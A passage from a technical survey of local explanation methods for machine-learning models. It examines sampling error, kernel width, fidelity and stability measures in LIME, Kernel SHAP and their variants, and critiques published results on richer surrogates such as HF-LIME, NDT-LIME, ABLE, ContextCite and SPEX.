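More samples bring the estimate closer to 1.68, but this is neither the steep local slope of 6 nor the overall slope of 1, so drawing more samples doesn't correct a badly chosen width. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* using synthetic data with eight features. A decision tree divided the inputs into six regions, and three features mattered in each. They ran LIME 100 times on one input per region to explain a random forest. In several regions, LIME repeatedly selected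 the features that the tree used for its splits and missed those that mattered locally. For one of these inputs, they reduced the spread of the altered inputs to a tenth, and LIME then selected the correct three features.

### Why large inputs need more samples

For features switched on or off with equal probability, $s^2$ is 1/4, so the standard error is $2\sigma_r/\sqrt{n}$. On the two-word text "not good", the surrogate is off by 0.15 on every version. If the analyst drew versions at random instead of querying all four, the standard error would be $0.3/\sqrt{n}$. After ten draws that is about 0.095, nearly as large as the coefficient of +0.1 for "good".

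The number of altered inputs needed depends heavily on the number of features, although the number of features does not appear in this formula. Suppose a prediction moves by 0.6 in total, spread evenly over the features, and residuals are still around 0.15. With 30 features, each coefficient is 0.02, and it takes about 900 altered inputs to make that twice its standard error. With 600 features, each coefficient is 0.001, and the same ratio takes 360,000. With more features, it is also more likely that an irrelevant one will look important. Among 600 features with no effect, the largest estimated coefficient will usually be more than three standard errors from zero.

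Features with nearly equal coefficients can swap places in the ranking from one draw to the next, even when every coefficient is fairly precise. If two such features compete for the last place in a list of five, a tiny difference between draws decides which one the reader sees.

Distance weights can also leave very few altered inputs that count. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

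$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the weight of altered input $i$. It gives roughly the number of equally weighted inputs that would be as informative. Take 30 features, each removed half the time, and let each removal multiply the weight by 0.5. Then 5,000 altered inputs are worth about 210. If each removal multiplies the weight by 0.2, they are worth a handful at most, which is too few to estimate 30 coefficients. On the two-word text, the same factor of 0.2 costs only about half the sample. LIME's text sampler, which alters many texts only lightly, suffers less from this than its image sampler.

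Some explanations are stable. Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest on twelve columns of data to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. LIME chose mostly the same five features across 50 runs, including race and age.

### GLIME and the vanishing weights

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) attributes LIME's instability to sample weights so small that the ridge penalty dominates the fit. The coefficients then shrink towards zero, as they did at very narrow widths in the previous section, and their ranking depends on which altered input happened to fall nearest the original.

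Their argument uses the weight $\exp(-m/\sigma^2)$ for an image with $m$ segments removed, and LIME's default kernel width for images, $\sigma = 0.25$. But the lime library pairs that width with cosine distance, which is $1 - \sqrt{(20-m)/20}$ when $m$ of 20 segments are removed. The two versions give very different weights.

| Segments removed, out of 20 | Weight in the GLIME paper | Weight with the library's defaults |
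|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 |
| 3 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.95 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.50 |
| 19 | 10⁻¹³² | 0.008 |

The diagnosis is clearly correct for the paper's formula. Among 1,000 random alterations of such an image, the closest will probably lack about three segments, so the total weight of all 1,000 is close to zero. With the library's defaults, however, 1,000 altered images are equivalent to about 890 equally weighted ones, and the penalty shrinks the coefficients by only about 1%. Most of the instability at those defaults must therefore be ordinary sampling error.

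The GLIME paper's experiments support this reading. Under the paper's formula, a sample missing ten segments gets a weight of one half when the width is about 3.8. Tan and colleagues found LIME about equally stable at widths of 1 and 5 with the penalty, without it, and with all weights set to 1. Differences appeared at widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

The diagnosis does apply to other software, such as Xplique, an explanation library from DEEL. Xplique uses Euclidean distance by default, and according to its documentation, all the weights will be close to zero unless the user adjusts the width to the size of the input.

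The remedy in the GLIME paper is to draw nearby inputs more often instead of weighting distant ones down. GLIME-Binomial keeps each segment with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives every altered image a weight of 1. As the sample grows, this leads to the same surrogate as LIME with the paper's weights. In the example with 30 features and a factor of 0.2 per removal, the sampler keeps each feature with probability 1/1.2, or 83%. An altered input then lacks five features on average, and all 5,000 count in full. This is a large gain for anyone who wants a narrow neighbourhood.

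Tan and colleagues measured the gain on 100 photographs from ImageNet. They ran each method with ten seeds and compared the resulting lists of the top 20 segments by Jaccard index (the number of segments in both lists divided by the number in either). At a width of 0.25, LIME scored only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples. For an image with 40 segments, two random lists of 20 would score about 0.33. GLIME-Binomial was stable with 200 to 400 samples.

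That last result is hard to reconcile with the formula. At a width of 0.25, the sampler keeps each segment with probability 0.9999999. For an image with 20 segments, the chance that any of 400 samples differs from the original is about one in a thousand. A regression on 400 copies of the same image gives the same result every time but contains no information about the segments. Either the experiment scaled the distance differently from the formula, or the results were stable at this width only because the samples were identical. At 0.5 the problem is much milder, since about 30% of the samples lack at least one segment.

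The paper also proves that a sample size of order $d^9\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}$ is enough for LIME with $d$ features, while $d^5\,e^{4/\sigma^2}$ is enough for GLIME-Binomial, leaving out factors that depend on the required accuracy. Tan and colleagues conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples. But both results are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so comparing them doesn't prove this. At a width of $\sigma = 0.25$, even the smaller bound contains a factor of about $10^{28}$.

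A variant called GLIME-Gauss adds normal noise to the input, as C-LIME does. It was also stable with 200 to 400 samples, but it describes the model in a different neighbourhood from LIME's, so its stability is no evidence that LIME's own coefficients can be found with so few samples.

### A test for when to stop

Instead of setting the number of samples in advance, the analyst can keep drawing until the list of features stops changing. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, turned this into a statistical test. The Lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most strongly correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates and accepts the winner only if

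$$\hat{c}_1 - \hat{c}_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}}$$

where $\hat{c}_1$ and $\hat{c}_2$ are the two correlations, $v/n$ is the estimated variance of the difference between them, and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The 2 is there because the test asks whether a second run would choose the same feature, and the second run has a random draw of its own.

If the gap is too small, S-LIME estimates how many samples would settle it,

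$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p}}\right)^2$$

where $Z_p$ is the value that the current gap reaches. A gap that reaches only 0.84 after 1,000 samples calls for about 3,800. The program then starts again with the larger sample, up to a limit set by the user. Without a limit, two equally important features would keep it running indefinitely.

Zhou and colleagues compared LIME, using 1,000 samples, with S-LIME on two black boxes, running each method 20 times. The first black box was a random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements. The second was a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 features (25 variables recorded over 24 hours). The table gives the average Jaccard index between runs.

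| Features compared | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Sepsis patient 1, LIME | Sepsis patient 1, S-LIME | Sepsis patient 2, LIME | Sepsis patient 2, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Top 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Top 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

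For the tumour, LIME always ranked the same two features highest, but their order varied between runs. For the sepsis cases, two runs on the same patient typically shared only one or two of their five features.

S-LIME could use up to 10,000 samples for the tumour and 100,000 for each sepsis patient, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of drawing more samples. Its remaining disagreement on the tumour came from two features, mean radius and worst concave points, which had almost equal local effects. Running thousands of extra queries to rank these two features seems wasteful when the analyst could report that they are tied.

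The 5% error rate applies to each choice separately. If all five choices only just pass, the chance that a second run differs somewhere can be over 20%. The test also checks only which features enter the list, not how precise their coefficients are. It was designed for the Lasso, whereas lime by default uses forward selection for lists of up to six features and takes the features with the largest weights for longer lists. Zhou and colleagues expect a similar test would work for forward selection. They also warn that even a stable linear surrogate with a few features may not suit a recurrent network.

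### Intervals and the number of samples still needed

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME, which attaches an interval to every coefficient, and BayesSHAP, its Kernel SHAP counterpart. BayesLIME treats the gap between network and surrogate as random noise and calculates which coefficients are plausible given the altered inputs sampled so far. Its central estimates are the same as LIME's, and the intervals need no extra queries.

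Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 altered inputs and checking how often they contained the coefficients from a run with 10,000. A 95% interval should contain them 95% of the time. Across two tabular datasets and several classes of images, BayesLIME's intervals contained them between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's between 87.9% and 98.4%.

These are good results for 100 queries, but they may not carry over to narrow neighbourhoods. BayesLIME assumes that outputs with low weights are noisier, when they are simply less relevant. As a result its intervals shrink with the number of altered inputs $n$, while the real error depends on $n_{\text{eff}}$. In the example above, where 5,000 altered inputs are worth 210, the intervals would be about five times too narrow. A robust standard error avoids this problem, and also allows for misfit that varies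 across the neighbourhood. For one feature it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \pi_i^2\,(a_i - \bar{a})^2\,r_i^2}}{\sum_i \pi_i\,(a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

where $a_i$ is the altered value, $\bar{a}$ is the weighted average of those values and $r_i$ is the residual. Statistical packages compute the version for many features.

The same theory predicts how many more altered inputs the analyst needs. After a first batch of $S$, the number still to draw is

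$$G = \frac{4\,s_S^2}{\bar{\pi}_S\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

where $s_S^2$ is the average weighted squared residual, $\bar{\pi}_S$ is the average weight, $z$ is 1.96 for 95% intervals and $W$ is the desired precision. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the coefficient to either end. Anyone who wants the whole interval to have width $W$ must halve it first, which takes about four times as many samples. For "not good" with equal weights, a precision of ±0.05 takes about 140 draws in total and ±0.01 takes about 3,500.

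In a test on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, starting from 200 altered inputs, the intervals were close to the desired precision. The predicted number of altered inputs ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest setting and from 200 to 20,000 for stricter ones, so a default that is wasteful for one image can be far too small for another of the same digit. Defaults also vary between programs, with Xplique using 150 altered inputs and Interpreto, a library for language models by FOR-SIGHT-AI, using 100. All else equal, Interpreto's standard errors would be about seven times those from lime's default of 5,000 for text.

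### Choosing informative queries

When the number of queries is limited, the analyst can choose the inputs that are likely to be most informative. Slack and colleagues propose focused sampling, which generates many candidate inputs, calculates the surrogate's uncertainty about each, and sends mainly the most uncertain ones to the network. On photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling took 300 queries to produce an explanation within a distance of 0.1 of one made with 10,000 queries, while random sampling took more than 450.

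Favouring some inputs over others can change the explanation as well as the speed, because a linear surrogate of a nonlinear network depends on where the sampled points lie. Slack and colleagues tested for this bias and found that the distance had fallen to about 0.06 after 1,000 queries. This suggests little bias for these images but doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

UnRAvEL goes further and replaces the linear surrogate during sampling. Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, fit a Gaussian process, a flexible model that also estimates its own uncertainty at every point. The next altered input is the $x$ that maximises

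$$\sigma_n(x) - \left\lVert x - x_0 - \frac{\bar{\sigma}\,\epsilon}{\log n} \right\rVert$$

Here $\sigma_n(x)$ is the model's uncertainty after $n$ queries, $x_0$ is the explained input, $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average spread of the features in the training data, and $\epsilon$ is random. The first term favours unfamiliar inputs and the second favours inputs near $x_0$. The random offset shrinks as $n$ grows, so the samples gradually move closer to $x_0$.

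Saini and Prasad took ten records from each of five tables and explained each record 50 times, with 100 altered inputs per run. They compared the top five features across runs using Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index), so a lower score means more agreement. On the three classification tables, LIME scored between 0.52 and 0.83 and UnRAvEL between 0.15 and 0.30. On one of the two regression tables, UnRAvEL did slightly worse than LIME, at 0.701 against 0.687, although a version with a linear kernel scored 0.503.

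Better sampling may not explain all of the gain. UnRAvEL's neighbourhood is narrower than LIME's and shrinks during the run, so the two methods estimate different things. UnRAvEL also ranks features by how quickly the output varies with each one, which doesn't show the direction of the effect. A patient could learn that blood pressure mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

### Sampling error in Kernel SHAP

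Kernel SHAP's stability depends on the number of features. With ten features, there are only 1,022 ways to keep some and remove others, so Kernel SHAP can query them all and get the same coefficients every time. Saini and Prasad's claim that it "successfully counters the stability issue" holds in that case. With 20 features, there are over a million ways, so it has to draw a sample, and the coefficients vary with the sample, as LIME's do. BayesSHAP's intervals are meant to measure that variation.

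The sampling method matters even more for Kernel SHAP than for LIME because Kernel SHAP's weights are so uneven. With $M$ features, the combinations that keep exactly $k$ of them have a total weight of $(M-1)/[k(M-k)]$. For $M = 20$, the 40 combinations that keep or remove a single feature have 30% of the weight but make up only 0.004% of all combinations. Uniform sampling would almost never draw them. It is better to query all 40, then the 380 that keep or remove two features, which have another 16% of the weight, and sample only from the rest.

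Checking that Kernel SHAP's coefficients add up to the right total does not show that enough samples were drawn. Kernel SHAP has to match the network on the full and empty inputs, so the total is right even after a very small sample, with errors in some coefficients balancing errors in others.

Kernel SHAP usually fills in removed columns with values from a set of background records. If the analyst picks those records at random, picking a new set also changes the explanation, even when the program queries every combination of columns.

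### A procedure

1. Hold everything fixed except the draw of altered inputs. For images this includes the segments, because lime has a separate seed for the segmentation algorithm and picks a new one for each explanation unless the user sets it. For Kernel SHAP it includes the background records.

2. Calculate $n_{\text{eff}}$. If it is not many times the number of features, change the sampler so that it produces nearby inputs more often. Adding samples from the old one will hardly help.

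3. Run the explanation with at least ten seeds. For each feature, record the average coefficient, the standard deviation across runs, and how many runs placed the feature in the list. Ten runs give the standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so small differences in it mean little.

4. If the standard deviation is too large for the decision at hand, increase the sample. To reduce it by a factor of three, use nine times as many altered inputs.

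5. Fit the final surrogate to the altered inputs from all the runs together. With ten runs, its standard errors are about a third of those for a single run.

6. Report an interval for every coefficient. If two features trade places between runs, report them as tied.

When ten runs would require too many queries, resampling is a rough substitute. The analyst draws 5,000 altered inputs with replacement from the 5,000 already queried, refits the surrogate, and repeats this a few hundred times without querying the network again. The spread of the coefficients across refits estimates the sampling error if $n_{\text{eff}}$ is large enough.

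A published explanation should give the interval as well as the seed. For "not good" with 100 random draws, the entry would be "good: +0.10, 95% interval +0.04 to +0.16". This interval reflects only the variation from random sampling for this one network, and the value for a retrained network could fall well outside it.

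## Measuring the fit and choosing a richer surrogate when it is poor

The interval of +0.04 to +0.16 for "good" measures how precisely LIME has estimated that coefficient, but the surrogate is still off by 0.15 on all four scores. More samples can't reduce this error. The analyst has to measure it and, if it is too large, narrow the neighbourhood or change the surrogate.

### Fidelity

The usual measure of fidelity is a weighted $R^2$:

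$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - \bar{f}\,\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the weighted average of the network's outputs. A surrogate scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than always predicting $\bar{f}$.

The altered inputs in this formula should be ones that were not used to fit the surrogate. The lime library reports $R^2$ on the same inputs it used for the regression, which makes little difference with 5,000 inputs and ten features. But with 100 inputs and 30 features, even if the features were unrelated to the output, $R^2$ would be about 0.30 on the inputs used for the fit and about −0.45 on new ones.

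The root mean squared error measures the typical gap between surrogate and network, in the same units as the output. It is worth reporting alongside $R^2$ because a surrogate may have an $R^2$ of zero and still make only tiny errors when the network's probabilities barely vary.

Both measures are averages over the neighbourhood, so a surrogate can score well and still be wrong about the explained input. A high $R^2$ also doesn't settle which width to use, since the ripple function had a high $R^2$ at two widths that gave different slopes. A surrogate that fits well on unrealistic inputs may also fit poorly on real ones. For example, suppose the model for the table with two matching thermometers is now $f = 10(x_1 - x_2) + \sin(5x_1)$. If the analyst draws the two readings independently from a standard normal distribution, the surrogate is $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and its $R^2$ is 0.998. On real records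 the two readings are equal, so the surrogate always predicts zero while the model's output varies between −1 and 1, and the surrogate's $R^2$ is 0. Where real records near the input exist, the analyst should compute the score on them too.

### Stability

In *Statistical Stability Indices for LIME* (2020), Visani and colleagues proposed two measures of seed stability. The analyst runs the explanation $m$ times, and each run $r$ gives a list $A_r$ of $p$ features. The variables stability index is the average share of features that two runs have in common:

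$$\text{VSI} = \binom{m}{2}^{-1} \sum_{r<s} \frac{|A_r \cap A_s|}{p}$$

The coefficients stability index compares the confidence intervals that different runs give for the same feature. It is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, averaged over the features.

The variables index scores partial overlap higher than the Jaccard index does. Two lists of five that share four features score 0.80 on the first and 0.67 on the second, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Tables with few columns inflate both indices. In a table with six columns, any two lists of five share at least four. Wide intervals inflate the coefficients index because they nearly always overlap, so an analyst who draws too few samples can get a good score because every run is imprecise.

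Other papers compare whole lists of coefficients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Large coefficients dominate this measure. If one run gives two features coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 and the next gives them 0.9 and −0.1, the similarity is still 0.98, although the second coefficient has changed sign.

For input stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the explanation changes near the input:

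$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of coefficients for $x$, and $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is a set of similar inputs that the network puts in the same class. A low value means a stable explanation. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that this measure assumes the network behaves similarly on similar inputs. For the ripple function at a width of 0.001, the slope falls from 6 to −4 over a distance of 0.0314. The estimate is therefore at least 317, but the explanation should change that fast.

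Their alternative divides the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the network's raw output, or by the change in its internal activations if the analyst can access them. This doesn't penalise an explanation for changing when the network does. But percentages exaggerate changes in small coefficients, since a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.3 to 0.6.

*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) instead gives the top features more weight. Each feature's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so with 20 features the top five carry 63.5% of the total, compared with 25% under equal weights. Because the ranks come from the original explanation, a feature that jumps from last place to first after a small change in the input gets very little weight, although a reader would find the jump alarming.

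Stability is worth having only once the fit is acceptable. An explainer that always answered "age, then income" would get a perfect score on every one of these stability measures, because its answer would never vary between runs or between patients. DLIME, which makes no random draws, shows a milder form of this problem in practice. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) tested it on eight datasets. Its seed stability was exactly 1 on all eight, but its $R^2$ ranged from 0.26 to 0.76, and it fitted worse than ordinary LIME on four.

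### Tests with known answers

Fidelity and stability don't directly show whether an explanation identifies the right features. Testing that requires knowing which features the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in 2016 with text classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

Amoukou and Brunel set a harder test, with models that use different columns in different regions. The simplest follows the example from the section on width, where $x_6$ decides whether columns 1 and 2 or columns 3 and 4 are active, and adds the two active columns. Every column is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The second model has the same structure but includes squares and square roots, and the third has two switching columns and multiplies pairs of columns together. If $k$ columns matter for a record, the score is the share of them that appear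 among the explainer's top $k$. The switching columns don't count.

| Method | Sums | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LOCO, a global method | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Picking at random among the columns that count would score about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.50 on the three models, so LIME is barely better than chance on two of them and slightly worse on the third. It does about as well as LOCO, which gives every record the same explanation.

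LIME's default settings explain much of this. With six columns, each change of bin still leaves a record with 86% of its weight. Altered records on the correct side of the switch then carry only 52% of the total weight, so the inactive formula influences the surrogate almost as much as the active one. The rest comes from the binning, because a column's coefficient depends on how far its bin lies from the others. An unused column with a value of 0.8 gets a coefficient of about 0.48, while a used column with a value of 0.2 gets about 0.17. If each change left a record with 10% of its weight instead, the coefficients would be about 0.15 and 0.28, which correctly ranks the used column higher. The test is strong evidence against LIME's default width, but it doesn't show that every linear surrogate would fail.

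R-LOCO also has an advantage here because it looks for regions, and the test models are made of regions. It scored 0.94 or more on all three when given the true regions, but 0.67 on the products when it had to find them itself. Amoukou and Brunel warn that a "ground truth" explanation is hard to define outside models like these.

### When explainers disagree

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real network, so people often run several explainers and check whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists and found that most had seen explanations that contradicted one another. They also compared six explainers, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on tabular, text and image data. Their measures included the proportion of top features that two explainers share, and whether those features also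 have the same rank and sign. Disagreement was common, and practitioners mostly resolved it with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

Explainers disagree partly because they cover different neighbourhoods, as Han and colleagues showed. Laberge and colleagues (2024) responded by searching for regions of the data in which several explainers agree. Amoukou and Brunel compared this approach with R-LOCO on two real datasets. They set the top-ranked columns to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. R-LOCO did better on diabetes data. On Californian house prices, it did better for the top three columns and slightly worse beyond that.

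Agreement between explainers is weak evidence that they are right. On "not good", Kernel SHAP and the equally weighted line give identical coefficients, −0.3 and +0.1, and both are misleading about "good" in that text. In the piecewise test, LIME and Shapley values shared a fault because both average over records on the wrong side of the switch. When explainers disagree, the analyst should check what each one measures.

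### What other surrogates can capture

If the fit is poor at every width the analyst would consider, the remaining option is a surrogate that can bend or branch.

| Surrogate | What it can capture | What the reader has to take in |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The average effect of each feature | One coefficient per feature |
| Weighted sum with pair terms | Effects that depend on one other feature | Up to 435 more coefficients for 30 words |
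| Rule | A combination of conditions that is enough for the prediction | One rule, which is silent about inputs that fail it |
| Decision tree | Jumps, and effects that differ between branches | A path of yes-or-no tests; the number of leaves can double with each level |
| Spline | Bends in a feature's effect, and products of features | Several thresholds and slopes per feature |

A tree with four leaves exactly reproduces the scores of all four versions of "not good". Its $R^2$ is 1 whichever word it splits on first, but the credit it gives each word depends on that order. To explain the text, the analyst can follow its path through the tree and note how the average score changes at each split. If the tree splits on "not" first, the average falls from 0.55 to 0.4 and then, at "good", to 0.3, so "good" lowers the score. If it splits on "good" first, the average rises from 0.55 to 0.6 and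 then falls to 0.3 at "not", so "good" raises the score.

$R^2$ measures the fit of the whole surrogate, so a high value applies to the explanation only if the reader sees the whole surrogate. If software reduces a tree or a spline to one number per feature, the reader again has only a list of coefficients whose fidelity nobody has measured.

Testing on fresh inputs is also more important for flexible surrogates than for linear ones. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, report an $R^2$ close to 1 for tree surrogates on network-traffic data, far higher than for the usual ridge regression. But a tree with enough leaves reaches an $R^2$ of 1 on its own training inputs whatever the black box does. Their black boxes were also mostly trees and forests, which another tree can copy easily,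 and none was a neural network.

### Splines: HF-LIME

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduced HF-LIME, whose surrogate is a spline made of hinge functions. A hinge such as $\max(0, x - t)$ is zero up to the threshold $t$ and rises in a straight line after it. The surrogate is a weighted sum of hinges and products of hinges, and the fitting procedure chooses the thresholds. Two hinges are enough to reproduce $|x|$, which no single line can fit on both sides of zero.

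HF-LIME takes its altered inputs from LEMON's sampler but fits a spline to them where LEMON fits a linear model, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the spline. Shrestha and colleagues used five tables with 9 to 32 columns and scored each surrogate on 50,000 fresh inputs. They report that, across all their black boxes, HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's and 64.8% lower than LIME's.

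The gain was much smaller for the neural network, which had three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Averaged over all tables and widths, the published errors were 17% lower than LEMON's for the network and 44% lower for a random forest. The network's average errors in predicted probability at each width were as follows.

| Width | LIME | LEMON (line) | HF-LIME (spline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
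| 0.3 | 0.191 | 0.106 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.173 | 0.126 |
| 1.0 | 0.281 | 0.215 | 0.174 |
| $0.75\sqrt{n}$ (default, $n$ columns) | 0.569 | 0.253 | 0.241 |
| 4.0 | 0.760 | 0.302 | 0.249 |

The spline hardly helps at the default width. A line fitted at a width of 0.5 has a lower error than a spline at the default, partly because the network's output varies less in a smaller neighbourhood. LIME's average errors at the two largest widths, 0.57 and 0.76, look suspicious because always predicting 0.5 could never miss a probability by more than 0.5. They suggest a mismatch between how LIME's surrogate was fitted and how it was scored, so the comparison with LEMON is more trustworthy.

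HF-LIME's last step computes each feature's contribution by adding up the coefficients of all the hinges for that feature in the spline. Taken literally, this gives $|x|$ a contribution of 2 at every input, because both of its hinges have a coefficient of 1. But only one hinge is active at a time, so the function's slope is never 2. It would be better to show the reader each feature's curve with the explained input marked on it.

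### Neural decision trees: NDT-LIME

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's NDT-LIME starts by fitting an ordinary decision tree to the altered records. It then converts the tree into a small neural network, with one neuron for each split and one for each leaf, and replaces the hard yes-or-no tests with smooth ones. This lets it adjust all the thresholds and leaf values together to reduce the weighted error, whereas ordinary tree fitting sets the splits one at a time and can't revise them.

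They explained a network with four hidden layers (512, 256, 128 and 64 neurons) on eight tabular datasets. The $R^2$ of each surrogate was as follows.

| Dataset | Columns | Line | Tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 4 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 64 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
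| California housing | 8 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames housing | 80 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

A richer surrogate usually fits better, but not always. On Ames housing, the linear surrogate fit better than both trees, probably because the network's output there is close to a weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate with many small steps. An analyst should try a linear surrogate first and keep it if it fits. Better sampling can also improve the fit as much as a richer surrogate can. GLIME, which keeps the linear surrogate, scored 0.83 on breast cancer and 0.91 on Ames housing, higher than the neural tree on both, though its scores were measured over its own neighbourhood.

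The extra flexibility makes the explanations less stable across random seeds. On the digits, the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.98 for the linear surrogate and 0.82 for the neural tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variety may help uncover a more insightful explanation, but a reader who sees only one run cannot tell whether it produced that explanation.

They also claim that the reader can still follow a path from the root of the neural tree to a leaf. At the smoothness they used, a value half a unit past a threshold produces a signal of 0.46 instead of 1, so most records go partly down several branches at once and no single path accounts for the prediction.

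This study also provides evidence on whether larger networks are harder to explain. As Bouyahia and Kalogeratos added hidden layers, the line's fit got worse, and with three or more layers its $R^2$ was often below 0.2. That supports Maratea and Ferone's argument. But the network in the main comparison has four hidden layers, and the line's $R^2$ never fell below 0.24 on it. Adding layers also increases both depth and parameter count, so the worse fit can't be attributed to parameter count alone. The networks are small by current standards, but the one for breast cancer is certainly overparametrised, with roughly 190,000 parameters for 569 patients.

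### A line fitted at the boundary: ABLE

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) keeps a linear surrogate but changes where it is fitted. The method makes 150 slightly altered copies of the explained record. It searches from each copy for a small change that flips the network's predicted class, then for a small change that flips it back. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the decision boundary. A logistic regression trained on all 300 points then approximates the boundary.

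Across 18 combinations of dataset and network, the best version of ABLE had an average $R^2$ of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. Three of the four versions of ABLE, including this one, need the network's gradients, so they don't treat the network as a black box in the sense used here. The fourth only queries the network. It scored 0.831 and took about 20 times as long as LIME.

The comparison favours ABLE because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood had a radius of 0.2 on standardised columns. In a table with 30 columns, a shift of that size changes each value by about 0.04 standard deviations, and most networks are nearly linear over such a short distance. LIME had to fit a far wider area. A fair test would score both methods on the same inputs.

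ABLE's coefficients also describe something different, the nearest stretch of the decision boundary, which may be far from the explained record. This is probably the most useful thing to know about a loan applicant whom the network narrowly rejected. But for a patient with a predicted risk of 99%, the coefficients describe the network's behaviour near a hypothetical patient with quite different values, and give little information about how its output varies around the real one.

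### Sparse and interacting surrogates for language models

These experiments use tables with at most 80 columns. A language model's prompt can contain hundreds of sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *ContextCite*, which explains which parts of a supplied text a model relied on for its answer. The features are the sentences or passages of that text. ContextCite deletes random subsets of them, measures how probable the original answer $p$ remains, and fits

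$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ is present and 0 if not. The fit uses the Lasso, which suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got useful results from as few as 32 queries. Ordinary least squares couldn't even determine 100 weights from 32 queries.

A weighted sum can't distinguish passages that work together from passages that repeat each other. Suppose an answer needs two facts, each from a different passage, so the model's score is 1 only if both passages are present. If each passage is present half the time, the fitted weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The weights are the same if both passages state the same fact and either one is enough. Yet deleting one passage lowers the score to 0 in the first case and doesn't change it in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires a term for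 the pair, whose coefficient is +1 if the model needs both passages and −1 if either is enough.

With 1,000 passages there are 499,500 pairs and 166 million triples, so nobody can test them all. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the assumption that only a few of these interactions are large. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of features, with each feature coded +1 if present and −1 if absent. For "not good" this gives

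$$f = 0.55 - 0.15\,u_{\text{not}} + 0.05\,u_{\text{good}} - 0.15\,u_{\text{not}}u_{\text{good}}$$

so the pair matters as much as "not" and three times as much as "good". SPEX chooses which features to delete in patterns borrowed from error-correcting codes, which lets it identify the few large terms without testing every subset. Kang and colleagues applied it to inputs with around 1,000 features, where it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately.

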